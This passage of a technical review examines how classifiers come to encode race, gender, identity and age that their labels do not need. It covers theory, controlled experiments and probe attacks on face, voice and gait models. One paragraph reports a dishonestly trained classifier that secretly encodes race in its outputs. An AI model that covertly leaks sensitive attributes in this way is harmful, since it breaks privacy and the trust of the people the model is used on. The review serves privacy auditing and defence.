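When a neuron counts towards class +1, examples from that class that activate it pull its weights towards their features, and examples from class −1 that activate it push its weights away from theirs. The core features point in opposite directions in the two classes, so both adjustments gradually specialise the neuron by increasing its response to class +1 and reducing its response to class −1. By Theorem 4.1, after enough training, with high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons are active on nearly all examples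 of one class and almost none of the other.

The same adjustments also change the neuron's weight on each background feature. Every active example of the neuron's own class adds b to that weight, and every active example of the other class subtracts b. If the neuron's activity barely depends on any single background feature, the average push is proportional to

½ × (share of own class active) × (mean of b) − ½ × (share of other class active) × (mean of b).

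For a neuron active on 90% of its own class and 10% of the other, and an unrelated feature with mean 0.5, the additions minus the subtractions come to 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.2. A linear neuron passes on its weighted sum whether it is positive or negative, so every example counts, and the additions and subtractions cancel at 0.25 each.

| Neuron | Active on own class | Active on other class | Push on the unrelated feature |
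|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, before training | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| ReLU, slightly specialised | 60% | 40% | 0.05 |
| ReLU, strongly specialised | 90% | 10% | 0.20 |
| ReLU, fully specialised | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Linear | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The feature is equally common in both classes, but a specialised neuron gets almost all its updates from one class. Examples from the other class would cancel the feature's effect on the neuron's weights, but they don't activate the neuron.

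Theorem 4.2 covers a ReLU network trained with weight decay. After training, if each background weight is multiplied by its feature's mean, the sum is about as large as the core weights in a constant fraction of the neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Theorem 4.4 covers the same network with linear neurons. There, the weight on each background feature stays at most about 1/√d, roughly the size of the random starting weights, where d is the number of input dimensions. The linear network does not learn the feature, but a probe might still read it from those small weights, as Glocker and colleagues' probe read race from an untrained network.

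The added weight can also affect predictions in ways that a test on data like the training data would not reveal. In another theorem, Zhang and colleagues show that the trained ReLU network makes almost no errors on such data but has a large loss when the background features turn negative. Negative background features lower the weighted sums and can switch off neurons that would have responded to the core features.

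Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with other activation functions and training methods. They also trained a deep image network on ordinary photographs with added red borders that were unrelated to the labels. When they visualised the features the network had learned, the colours were clearly different from those in the features of a network trained without the borders.

The proof covers a much simpler network than a real face classifier, with two layers, two classes and output weights that stay fixed during training. Theorem 4.2 concerns the background features as a group, so it does not show that any one of them, such as skin tone, ends up with a large weight.

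The result also depends on the features never being negative. If developers centre a feature by subtracting its average, its mean and the push in the formula both become zero. A neuron with no weight on the feature would then not gain any, since high and low values would cancel even among the examples that activate it. A neuron that already has some weight on the feature is active slightly more often when the feature is high, so a push can remain, but it may strengthen or weaken the weight. Developers often centre their inputs, but this would not necessarily prevent contamination in a deeper network, because each ReLU layer passes only non-negative values to the next.

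Developers also train many models on a large general dataset before training them for a specific task. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this pre-training makes the network represent unrelated features linearly rather than removing them, which would reduce errors when conditions change. It would not reduce leakage, because a linear probe can easily read these features.

### When classification recovers the variables behind the data

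Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, reach a more general conclusion from stronger assumptions. They assume that a few underlying variables u generate each input. For a photograph of a face, these might be pose, lighting and age. They prove that a classifier trained to the lowest possible cross-entropy recovers u up to a linear map. Its representation may mix and rescale the variables, but a linear probe can undo this exactly.

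The proof starts from the fact that, at the lowest possible loss, the model's predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. In their model, each class c has a central direction v_c, and the probability of u within the class is proportional to exp(κ v_c · u), where κ sets how tightly the class clusters around its centre. The head gives class c a score of w_c · Z. Taking the logarithm of the odds between two classes a and b, and setting the predicted value equal to the true one, gives

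(w_a − w_b) · Z = κ (v_a − v_b) · u.

Each pair of classes therefore fixes one linear combination of the underlying variables. With enough different pairs, one can solve for all of them.

Suppose the second variable is S, and two classes have the centres (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) in the first two variables and zero in all others. Their difference is (1.2, 0), so the odds between them depend only on the first variable and the equation does not constrain S. If we add a third class centred on (0.8, 0.6), its difference from the first class is (0.2, −0.2), so the odds between those two depend on both variables. The original pair already gives the first variable, so S can be found by subtraction. At the lowest possible loss, S must therefore be fully readable, even though the third class differs only slightly from the first.

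The theorem requires all of the following:

- The underlying variables form a point on a sphere, and each class clusters around its centre in the way described, with the same κ for every class.
- All classes are equally common. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic.
- Different values of u always produce different inputs, and small changes in u produce small changes in the input.
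- The representation has as many dimensions as there are underlying variables, and the head is linear.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss over the whole population, which in practice would take unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible encoder.
- The differences between class centres span every direction. With d underlying variables, this takes at least d + 1 classes.

If S is one of the underlying variables and all these conditions hold, a linear probe can recover it perfectly from the representation, even though nobody labelled it. But the last condition requires S to help distinguish at least some of the classes. If no two classes differ along S, it drops out of every equation and the theorem does not apply. Premise 3 is about this case, so the theorem does not refute it. The theorem does count against the looser idea that a representation will encode an attribute only weakly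 if the attribute is only slightly relevant to the label.

A classifier with only two labels meets the last condition only if there is a single underlying variable, so the theorem cannot explain why race could be read from Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier. The theorem is more likely to apply to a model with thousands of classes. Whether it applies also depends on S, because the theory assumes variables that change continuously, and age is closer to this than a racial category is.

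Reizinger and colleagues tested how well the result holds in practice by training networks on artificial data. With five underlying variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the representation accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 variables, and to 65.5% with five variables but much more tightly clustered classes. Violating the assumptions did not always lower the figure much. It was 99.6% with one different distribution within the classes and 85.4% with another.

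They also tested networks trained on ImageNet, using people's annotations of the photographs as stand-ins for the underlying variables. Linear probes predicted most of the annotated factors significantly better than chance, but they could also predict some of these factors, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, from an untrained network.

Reizinger and colleagues also tested a case that the theorem does not cover. They used Shapes 3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with every combination of object shape, size, colour and viewing angle, so an object's size does not help to predict its shape. They trained an image network to classify shape, then predicted size from its representation. The correlation between predicted and true size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for predictions made directly from the pixels. Size was therefore much easier to predict from the representation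 than from the image, although the network did not need it to classify shape. The test did not include an untrained network for comparison, so it does not show how much of this difference came from training on shape.

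## Experiments where the attribute is made irrelevant to the label

Reizinger and colleagues could read an object's size from a network trained on shape, but they did not compare it with an untrained network, so they could not tell whether training was responsible. An earlier experiment included that comparison.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made 100,000 pictures of single objects, 100 for every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They sampled training pictures in which the three features were unrelated, so an object's colour did not help predict its shape. They trained image networks to name one feature, froze them, and used linear probes to predict the other two. Each probe chose among seven values, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

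### What an untrained network already encodes

A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, and from an untrained ResNet-50, which is deeper. Shape was harder to read and texture harder still. In AlexNet, accuracy for all three features fell through the next two layers, which Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed to 29 units each.

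They repeated the test with pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, where guessing would be right 4.3% of the time. Probes on the untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the large letter and the small one more than 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for probes on the untrained ResNet-50.

Training made the target feature easier to read wherever it was not already perfectly readable. It made the other features harder to read than in the untrained network, though probes still predicted them better than chance. In AlexNet, these unneeded features were easiest to read in the last convolutional layer and became harder to read in each layer after it. Premise 3 is right here that training makes unneeded features harder to read, but wrong that they disappear. Feature contamination can increase a network's weights on unrelated features, but these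 probes did not show those features becoming easier to read after training.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that training a network to generate molecules made almost no difference to what probes could read from it. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the same network with random weights. No property differed by more than 0.036, and probes for molecular size and weight did slightly better on the random network. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had changed it in ways that these probes did not detect.

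Two networks with similar probe scores can also organise their inputs differently. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained vision networks share far more structure than expected by chance, but that this structure differs strongly from what trained networks share.

### Ease of reading and correlation with the label

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network encodes an attribute more strongly when it is more closely related to the label. They made a second feature match the target feature in anywhere from 10% of pictures, which is no relationship, to 90%. The strength of the relationship made little difference below 90%, and the second feature was mostly about as readable as in the untrained network, or less so. It became slightly easier to read than before training only when the match reached 90%.

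Another experiment made two features match perfectly, so that a network could use either one to predict the label. The trained networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as how easily the features could be read from the network before training. The feature that was not favoured sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

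Another experiment replaced pictures with strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which depended on whether exactly one of two particular digits was a 1. Before training, probes read the easy feature correctly about 75% of the time and the hard feature no better than chance. After training, they could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label, but the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. A more flexible probe did little better.

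Premise 3 is best supported for attributes like the hard feature. A network has to compute such a feature before a probe can easily read it, and training does little to make it do so if the feature doesn't help predict the label. The network may still retain the inputs to the feature, since probes could recover a single input digit about 80% of the time even when the feature it belonged to did not predict the label.

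### Sentences in a single tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a feature useless by holding it constant. Their models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, roughly 70,000 out of about 393,000, and trained one set of models on these and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. No verb that marked the tense appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so a probe could not succeed by memorising verbs.

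| Model | Word vectors at the start | Tense probe, mixed-tense training | Tense probe, past-tense training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Pretrained | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network, average state | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Recurrent network, last state | Pretrained | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Sum of word vectors | Random | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| Recurrent network, average state | Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
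| Recurrent network, last state | Random | 63.9% | 62.9% |

Whether tense varied during training made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. The starting word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each word, had a large effect. Vectors pretrained on a large body of text accounted for more than half of the probes' improvement over guessing, so most of what the probes detected came from an earlier training task.

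Holding tense constant is a weak test of whether networks discard useless features. A model trained only on past-tense sentences gains nothing from recognising tense, but it also has no chance to learn to ignore the difference. Some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data, because the rule used to select past-tense sentences agreed with the probe data's own labels 89% of the time.

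Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task in which a feature irrelevant to the label varies at random. The network read two strings of the letters a and b and decided whether they started with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half the strings. A probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance, although the c had no bearing on the answer.

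They then varied the size of the representation from 600 numbers down to 10. The network performed its task equally well at every size, but the probe found the c less often in smaller representations, and making the probe larger did not reliably help. Limiting capacity can therefore remove a feature the task doesn't need, but this task needed very little capacity, and performance on a harder task might suffer from the same reduction.

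### Merged classes

A third design gives a network coarser labels than the data supports. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to predict only the five merged labels. Its representations formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones.

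To measure this, they had an algorithm split each merged class into two groups by position alone, then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten resulting groups. After they matched the groups to the original classes, the classifier identified the correct class for 93% of new photographs, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing from the merged label alone would be right at most half the time, because each label covers two equally common classes.

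The algorithm received the number of groups but not the original labels. If groups of people separated this cleanly, an attacker could sort them without the labelled examples that the usual attack requires, and would need labels only to identify which group was which.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained larger networks, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs but replaced the dataset's 1,000 classes with between 2 and 64 broad ones. A label with eight values carries at most three bits, yet networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded 1,000-class networks in how well their representations agreed with people's judgments of which objects are alike.

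This is indirect evidence about attributes, because Mehta and Bonner compared overall patterns of similarity rather than training probes. Much of the agreement could come from broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, which the coarsely trained networks separated sharply. The choice of labels also mattered, since networks trained on classes made from raw pixel statistics agreed with brain recordings less well than untrained networks did.

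### When the unneeded detail fades

An experiment much like Yang and colleagues' had the opposite result. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but with only two labels, one for the even-numbered classes and one for the odd-numbered. They measured what they call usable information,

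I_u(Z; S) = H(S) − L,

where H(S) is the uncertainty about an attribute S before seeing the representation, and L is the cross-entropy loss of a small neural network trained to predict S from it. Here S is the original class. Ten equally common classes give an uncertainty of 3.32 bits, and the even-or-odd label accounts for one of them. Usable information about the original class rose early in training, although the network never saw those classes. Around the hundredth pass through the data it began to fall, and it kept falling until nothing remained beyond the label.

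The results may disagree partly because the two groups used different measures. Kleinman and colleagues prove that usable information never exceeds mutual information, so a fall to zero in usable information does not prove that the information is gone. A decoder can even do better than chance and still score below zero. Suppose it predicts a yes-or-no attribute correctly 70% of the time but always assigns 90% probability to its answer. Its loss is −0.7 log₂ 0.9 − 0.3 log₂ 0.1, or about 1.10 bits, which is worse than the one bit it would get by assigning 50% to each answer. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not penalise overconfidence. Neither group applied the other's measure, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains.

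These results also depend on training settings. Kleinman and colleagues saw the late fall in information about the original classes only when each weight update used 128 photographs or fewer and the initial learning rate was large. With a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, that information rose and did not fall later. Sakamoto and Sato's analysis of neural collapse is consistent with this, since collapse takes ten times as many steps when the learning rate is cut tenfold. Yang and colleagues found that the strength of the smaller clusters depended on the learning rate and weight decay. They saw the clusters in two families of network but not in a third, VGG.

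The detail may not fade with more training. Yang and colleagues continued training for 1,000 passes through the data, and the smaller clusters were still visible.

The two studies agree more closely when the merged classes resemble each other. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 natural groups, such as aquatic mammals. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on these groups, it mixed crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, but kept bicycles apart from buses. When they merged the classes at random instead, the original classes separated much better. Kleinman and colleagues' network, trained on the natural groups, ended with little information about the individual classes.

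Networks may need to tell unlike classes apart to merge them under one label. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, point out that a network can separate vehicles from animals by wheels or paws, without distinguishing cats from dogs. It must distinguish them if the task is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. In small networks, training on the four separate classes consistently improved accuracy on this mixed task but never on separating vehicles from animals. The study measured accuracy, not what the representations encode, but the result suggests why aeroplanes and dogs stayed apart in Yang and colleagues' network. The network probably learned the distinction as a by-product of recognising both, even though the merged label seemed to make it unnecessary.

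### Depth and earlier training

Kleinman and colleagues also tested whether a network keeps an attribute that it needs only for an intermediate step. In their task, the input describes a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, whose sides are random. The network must choose the side with the target that matches the board's main colour. It has to work out the main colour to do this, but the correct side is independent of that colour. In a small network with five layers, usable information about the colour decreased in layers closer to the output and was about zero in the last layer.

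The result changed when they first trained the network to report the colour for 20 passes. After 80 more passes on the original task, the last layer still contained some of the colour information. Earlier training had a lasting effect here, as pretrained word vectors did for tense. An existing model adapted to a new task may therefore retain information about attributes that the new task alone would not have preserved.

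A network that must report different features at different times can also benefit from keeping features it does not currently need. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports that one such network, performing a memory task, represented an object's irrelevant features well when the object appeared, though less distinctly than the relevant ones.

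### Suppressed or deleted

Hermann and Lampinen describe the unneeded features in their networks as suppressed, because the features became harder to decode but did not vanish. Deletion requires that no classifier can predict the attribute from the representation better than the baseline, so a single failed probe cannot distinguish deletion from suppression.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied networks small enough to trace every contribution. Each network compressed 16 features into four numbers, from which it had to reconstruct all 16. The researchers gave two of the features, A and B, exactly opposite directions in the space of those four numbers. They then kept the encoder, the part that compresses the features, fixed and trained the output for B to stay near zero.

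The output became zero for nearly every input, and its AUC for detecting B fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. When Samanta and colleagues restored only the constant that the network adds to B's score before replacing negative scores with zero, the AUC rose to 0.82. Inputs with B still had higher scores than inputs without it, but training had pushed nearly all the scores below zero, so the output was the same for both. Someone who saw only the output would have concluded that the network could no longer detect B.

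When the encoder could change too, the representation lost most of its readable information about B. The encoder's weights for B shrank to about 1% of their original size, a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.51, and restoring the constant no longer helped. More flexible predictors could still detect some information about B.

Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken B, even when the loss placed no penalty on B's own output. Because 16 features share four numbers, B interferes with the reconstruction of the rest, and reducing its weight makes those outputs more accurate. This gives premise 3 a mechanism when space is scarce, since training can shrink a feature that interferes with the task without helping it. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier had 64 numbers and only one yes-or-no answer to produce, so there would be much less pressure to shrink its representation of race.

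A network may also lose the arrangement of its representations while keeping the information. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tracked how closely the distances between classes matched a dictionary's tree of categories, in which a tabby cat is nearer to a lion than to a lorry. The correlation reached 0.6 midway through training and then declined. A trained ResNet-50 could still sort photographs into animals, artefacts and everything else with 97.7% accuracy, because the class determines the category. In a ResNet-152 trained to the point of neural collapse, plots of individual photographs no longer showed the broad groups, but plots of the class averages showed them until the end of training.

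### From coloured shapes to people

X-rays of people who share a diagnosis but differ in race or sex are far more alike than pictures of an aeroplane and a dog. The better comparison is with crabs and lobsters, which a network may merge when they have the same label. Yang and colleagues' 93% is therefore a poor guide to how much information about a patient's race a disease model would retain.

Human attributes are also harder to remove than the features in these experiments because many weak cues may reveal an attribute such as a person's sex, whereas the added c was a single letter. In the earlier example, a majority vote of 101 websites was right about 98% of the time. If training halved each website's advantage over guessing, so that it matched a person's group 55% of the time instead of 60%, the vote would still be right about 84% of the time. A probe can therefore predict an attribute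 well even after training has weakened every cue for it, provided that the cues are numerous and their errors are independent.

The experiments also depend on a kind of control that researchers don't have over real photographs. Hermann and Lampinen could draw the same triangle in red or blue and know that colour was irrelevant to its shape. Researchers can balance a collection of photographs so that race and sex are uncorrelated, but they cannot change the race of a face and leave everything else the same. Skin tone, for instance, affects how shadows look, and a network might need to account for this when it judges the shape of a jaw. If a probe detects race in a gender classifier, training may have failed to discard the attribute, or the network may have used it in combination with other features.

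## Attributes recovered from models of faces, voices and reviews

Song and Shmatikov introduced the word overlearning in a 2020 study presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained each of seven models on one label, then tried to infer a different attribute from the last layer before its output. The gender classifier that revealed race was one of these models.

| Data | Label | Attribute | Cramér's V | Guessing the largest group | Probe |
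|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 photographs of faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 0.035 | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| 74,000 photographs of 500 people (FaceScrub) | Gender | Identity | 0.044 | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| 73,000 photographs of places | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 0.052 | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| 39,000 Yelp reviews by 137 people | Score from 1 to 5 | Author | 0.033 | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| 46,000 tweets by 151 people | Author's age | Author | 0.134 | 6.9% | 38.5% |
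| Medical records of 55,000 patients | Raised risk of death | Age, in nine ranges | 0.149 | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| 60,000 photographs of 2,000 people | Identity | Whether two faces come from one photo | none given | 68.5% | 88.0% |

Cramér's V measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The value of 0.035 for gender and race means race accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in gender.

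Song and Shmatikov trained each probe on half as many labelled examples as the model's training set contained. For the UTKFace photographs, this was about 9,000 faces labelled by race.

The V values of 0.044 and 0.052 are puzzling. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender, and each type of scene is either indoors or outdoors, so the attribute determines the label and the standard formula would give a V of 1. These two tests are closer to the experiments with merged classes, where a network trained on coarse labels still distinguished finer ones. Even so, the probe recovered far more than could be inferred from the label. Knowing someone's gender can at most double the accuracy of the best guess at their identity, from 1.4% to 2.8%, but the probe reached 33.7%.

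The models for places and for recognising people also started from layers pretrained on ImageNet, so some of what the probes detect in them may come from that pretraining. The UTKFace faces and the Yelp reviews are the clearest tests, because the attribute is neither closely related to the label nor a more detailed version of it.

### Training on faces of a single race

Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of one race only, so that the classifiers could not use race in combination with other features to predict gender. They then tried to infer race from the classifiers' representations of White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. They were right for about 62% of faces when the classifier had trained only on White or only on Black faces, and for about 61% when it had trained only on Asian or only on Indian faces.

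Race was almost as easy to read from a gender classifier trained on a single race as from the classifier trained on every group. The probe on the latter beat guessing by 19.7 percentage points, and at most 1.4 of those points depended on training with more than one race. If the argument were right, the single-race classifier would not have learned race. Race never varies in its training set, so it cannot help to predict gender there, either alone or in combination, and premises 2 and 4 both hold. The features that separate men from women within one race, such as brow shape, probably vary between races too.

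The test has the same weakness as the experiment with past-tense sentences, because nothing in training pushed the network to discard information about race. Song and Shmatikov also report no comparison with an untrained network, and Glocker and colleagues' probe recovered some information about race from such a network. So the gender classifiers encoded race, but this may not have been a result of learning to predict gender.

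The result means that leaving a group out of the training data does not stop a model from encoding who belongs to it. It also creates a problem for methods that suppress an attribute during training, because they need examples of that attribute.

### Retraining the model for another purpose

An attacker who has the whole model can also adapt it. Song and Shmatikov kept the early layers of their trained image and text networks, replaced the later layers with randomly initialized ones, and fine-tuned the networks to predict the sensitive attribute. They fine-tuned on a dataset 2% to 10% the size of the original training set, and compared the results with those of a network trained from scratch on the same examples.

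Starting from the gender classifier improved accuracy at identifying people in FaceScrub by 7 to 15 percentage points. Starting from the age classifier improved accuracy at identifying who wrote a tweet by 7 to 13 points. The gain for race was smaller, between 0.3 and 4.7 points. Song and Shmatikov write that the adapted models always did better, but on the medical records they did slightly worse with three of the five training set sizes. The comparison also leaves out a network pretrained on everyday photographs, which an attacker could download and which might improve accuracy as much.

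The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to disclose their purposes for collecting personal data. Song and Shmatikov argue that what a model learns cannot serve as a regulated purpose, because nobody can list everything it has learned. Someone can also use the model for a new purpose after its developer has erased the original data.

Researchers compared a network trained to predict gender with one trained to predict race or identity, to find out which layers the tasks share. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether photographs that are close together in one layer's representation are also close together in another's. The early layers of the two networks were very similar, and became so early in training. The early layers of each network had little in common with the late layers of the other. On the FaceScrub dataset, even the late layers were alike,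 which is less surprising because identity determines gender.

This suggests that gender and race classifiers begin with the same general-purpose features, such as edges and patches of colour. Premise 3 barely applies to these features, because predicting the label requires them and race can be computed from them. The finding does not explain why race could still be read from the last layer, where the two networks could differ more.

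Song and Shmatikov conjecture that varied training data is one reason models learn sensitive attributes. A gender label covers many kinds of face, and a network may need general features to give them all the same label. To test this, they trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people. The second network's representations differed more from those of an untrained network. This is consistent with the conjecture, but the evidence is indirect, because representations can change more during training without making race or identity easier to predict from them. Testing how well a probe could predict those attributes from each network's representations would have been better.

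### How far the 2020 results go

A probe that predicts race correctly for 62% of faces closes about a third of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy. An attacker who used it on a single intercepted representation would be wrong nearly four times in ten. Song and Shmatikov do not report the accuracy of a network trained directly on race with the same photographs, so we cannot tell how much of the recoverable information the gender classifier had lost. Identifying the right person among 500 a third of the time is a more serious breach of privacy, although the attacker can identify only people whose labelled photographs they already have.

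The networks were small even for 2020. The face classifier had five layers, followed a 1998 design, and used 50-by-50-pixel photographs as input. Current image models are much deeper, take larger images and usually start from general pretraining. Their better features might make race easier to infer, but their extra layers might also remove more information about race before the last layer. The 2020 figures are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

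The attack also needs access to the representation. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021) reports that the output of an ordinary gender classifier for UTKFace predicted whether a person was White no better than random guessing. But a dishonest developer can train a classifier to secretly encode race in its output. Race could be recovered from the output of one such classifier with an AUC of 0.89, while its AUC for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.94.

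### Leakage from the labels and from the model

A model that scores many labels at once can reveal more through its output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied networks that recognise objects in photographs of people from the COCO dataset, or what people are doing in photographs from the imSitu dataset. These networks were not trained to predict gender.

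Some leakage comes from the task itself. In COCO, pictures with plates show more women than men, so even a correct label of "plate" is a clue to gender. Wang and colleagues define dataset leakage as how accurately a classifier can predict gender from the correct labels alone, and model leakage as how accurately a classifier can predict it from the model's scores for those labels.

Directly comparing how much the model's scores and the correct labels reveal about gender would be unfair, because models make mistakes and the correct labels contain none. Wang and colleagues therefore changed labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model. If the model's scores reveal more about gender than these altered labels do, the model has added information about gender that the task did not require. The researchers call this difference bias amplification.

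They then discarded photographs until each label was about as common for men as for women, and trained new models on the rest. Guessing would be right half the time in every column below.

| | Correct labels | Labels as inaccurate as the model | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, all photographs | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% |
| Objects, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% |
| Actions, all photographs | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% |
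| Actions, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but much less from the models' scores. The amplification rose from 9.9 to 10.4 points for objects and from 20.5 to 21.6 points for actions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features cause the amplification. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to give "cooking" a higher score when a child is present. If women appear with children more often than men do across the whole collection, their pictures will get higher scores for cooking, and the scores will reveal gender even though the label does not. About half the amplification remained in both collections when the researchers covered every person with a black box, which is consistent with this explanation.

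Some of the gap may come from how it was measured. The classifiers that predicted gender from labels received only yes-or-no values, while those that predicted it from the model received its raw scores. A raw score distinguishes a barely likely "cooking" from a very likely one, so it can carry more information about the picture, including gender. Rounding the scores to yes or no before the comparison would show how much this matters.

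The result still shows a gap in premise 4. Balancing a dataset makes gender unrelated to each label, but not to the other things in the photographs that help predict the label.

### When the label is a person's identity

Premise 4 is false for a model trained to recognise people. A system that unlocks a phone or a bank account by face or voice has to distinguish its owner from strangers. If half the population are women, a system that compared only sex would reject half of all strangers and never the owner. Information about sex reduces error, so by premise 1 training should keep it.

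*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more formally. If a representation Z is enough to identify someone, and each person has one value of the sensitive attribute S, then Z is also enough to determine S. Telling apart 1,251 speakers takes about 10.3 bits, and sex supplies one of them, so no representation can identify everyone perfectly and be independent of sex.

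This proof covers people whom someone has already identified and labelled. A network could in principle give each person a random code, which would identify them perfectly but would not reveal the sex of anyone new. Researchers have to test the probe on people outside its training data to find out whether an attacker could use a real network to infer a new person's sex.

Öztürk and colleagues recovered gender and ethnicity from a face recognition network trained with a method called ArcFace. They trained classifiers on the network's representations of one photo collection and tested them on different people in other collections. The best classifier identified gender correctly 96.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and ethnicity, divided into four groups, 90.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. These figures are much higher than Song and Shmatikov's, but they come from a far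 larger network that was trained to identify people, a task that draws on gender and ethnicity.

A linear probe identified gender in the same representations only 65.1% of the time, so an audit with linear probes alone would have missed most of the leakage. In other face networks, a simple probe can be enough to detect it. In *SensitiveNets* (2019), a single added layer accurately classified gender and ethnicity from another face recognition network's features, even with 90% of them removed.

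### Voice, gaze, typing and gait

People can also be recognised by how they speak, move their eyes, type or walk. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such models on nine datasets. For each model, they trained several kinds of probe to predict gender and reported the result from the most accurate one.

| Signal | Models | Accuracy for gender | Larger gender's share of the people |
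|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 2 | 86.1% to 94.8% | 55% |
| Eye gaze | 2 | 56.9% to 77.8% | 53% to 57% |
| Typing and touch | 2 | 61.3% to 69.1% | 54% to 61% |
| Gait | 5 | 50.2% to 70.4% | 50% to 57% |

Khan and colleagues compare these figures with 50% and conclude that every model leaks gender. The right-hand column is a better baseline, and it makes the weaker results doubtful. Two gait models scored 50.2% and 50.6% on a collection of 53 people, 57% of them men. The highest score for typing, 69.1%, comes from a collection where 61% were men. Every accuracy for that collection is a multiple of 1/42, which suggests that the test used only 42 samples and so had a standard error of about seven points. The voice results are far too high for these doubts to apply.

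If identity training keeps gender because it helps to tell people apart, models that recognise people better might reveal it more. On the larger gait collection, which has 640 people, the five gait models rank in the same order for recognising people and for revealing gender, from 70.4% for the best to 61.9% for the worst. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports a similar tendency in networks that recognise people by their bodies. Of the two voice models, however, WavLM made about five times as many errors as ECAPA-TDNN at recognising speakers but revealed gender more often.

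The stronger body-recognition networks also kept more information about the camera angle. Angle does not distinguish one person from another, although a network may need it to allow for how a body looks from the side. These representations therefore hold some extra information for reasons other than its usefulness in telling people apart.

How a model learns to identify people may also matter. For eye movements, Khan and colleagues compared a network trained to choose from a fixed list of users with one trained to place recordings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The second network revealed gender more often on all three gaze datasets, by 20 points on one and by four and nine on the others. The two networks also differ in design, so the training goal may not explain the whole difference.

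### Age, and what transcription discards

Age is harder to read from a voice than gender, which may be easy because it strongly affects pitch. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, trained a speaker network without speaker labels by having it match two altered versions of the same recording. A linear probe then identified gender with 90% accuracy, in a collection where 80% of the speakers were men.

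A linear probe scored 38% at sorting speakers into three age groups, and a nonlinear probe scored 45%. Olijslager and colleagues conclude that the network encodes age mostly in a nonlinear form. The evidence for this is thin, because the linear probe did better on a second set of speakers, by 43% to 40%, and all four scores are below the share of speakers in the youngest group, which was 55.5%. Their paper also cites earlier work on larger speech models in which probes estimated age to within about five years on average, so age can be read from some voice representations even if this network shows little of it.

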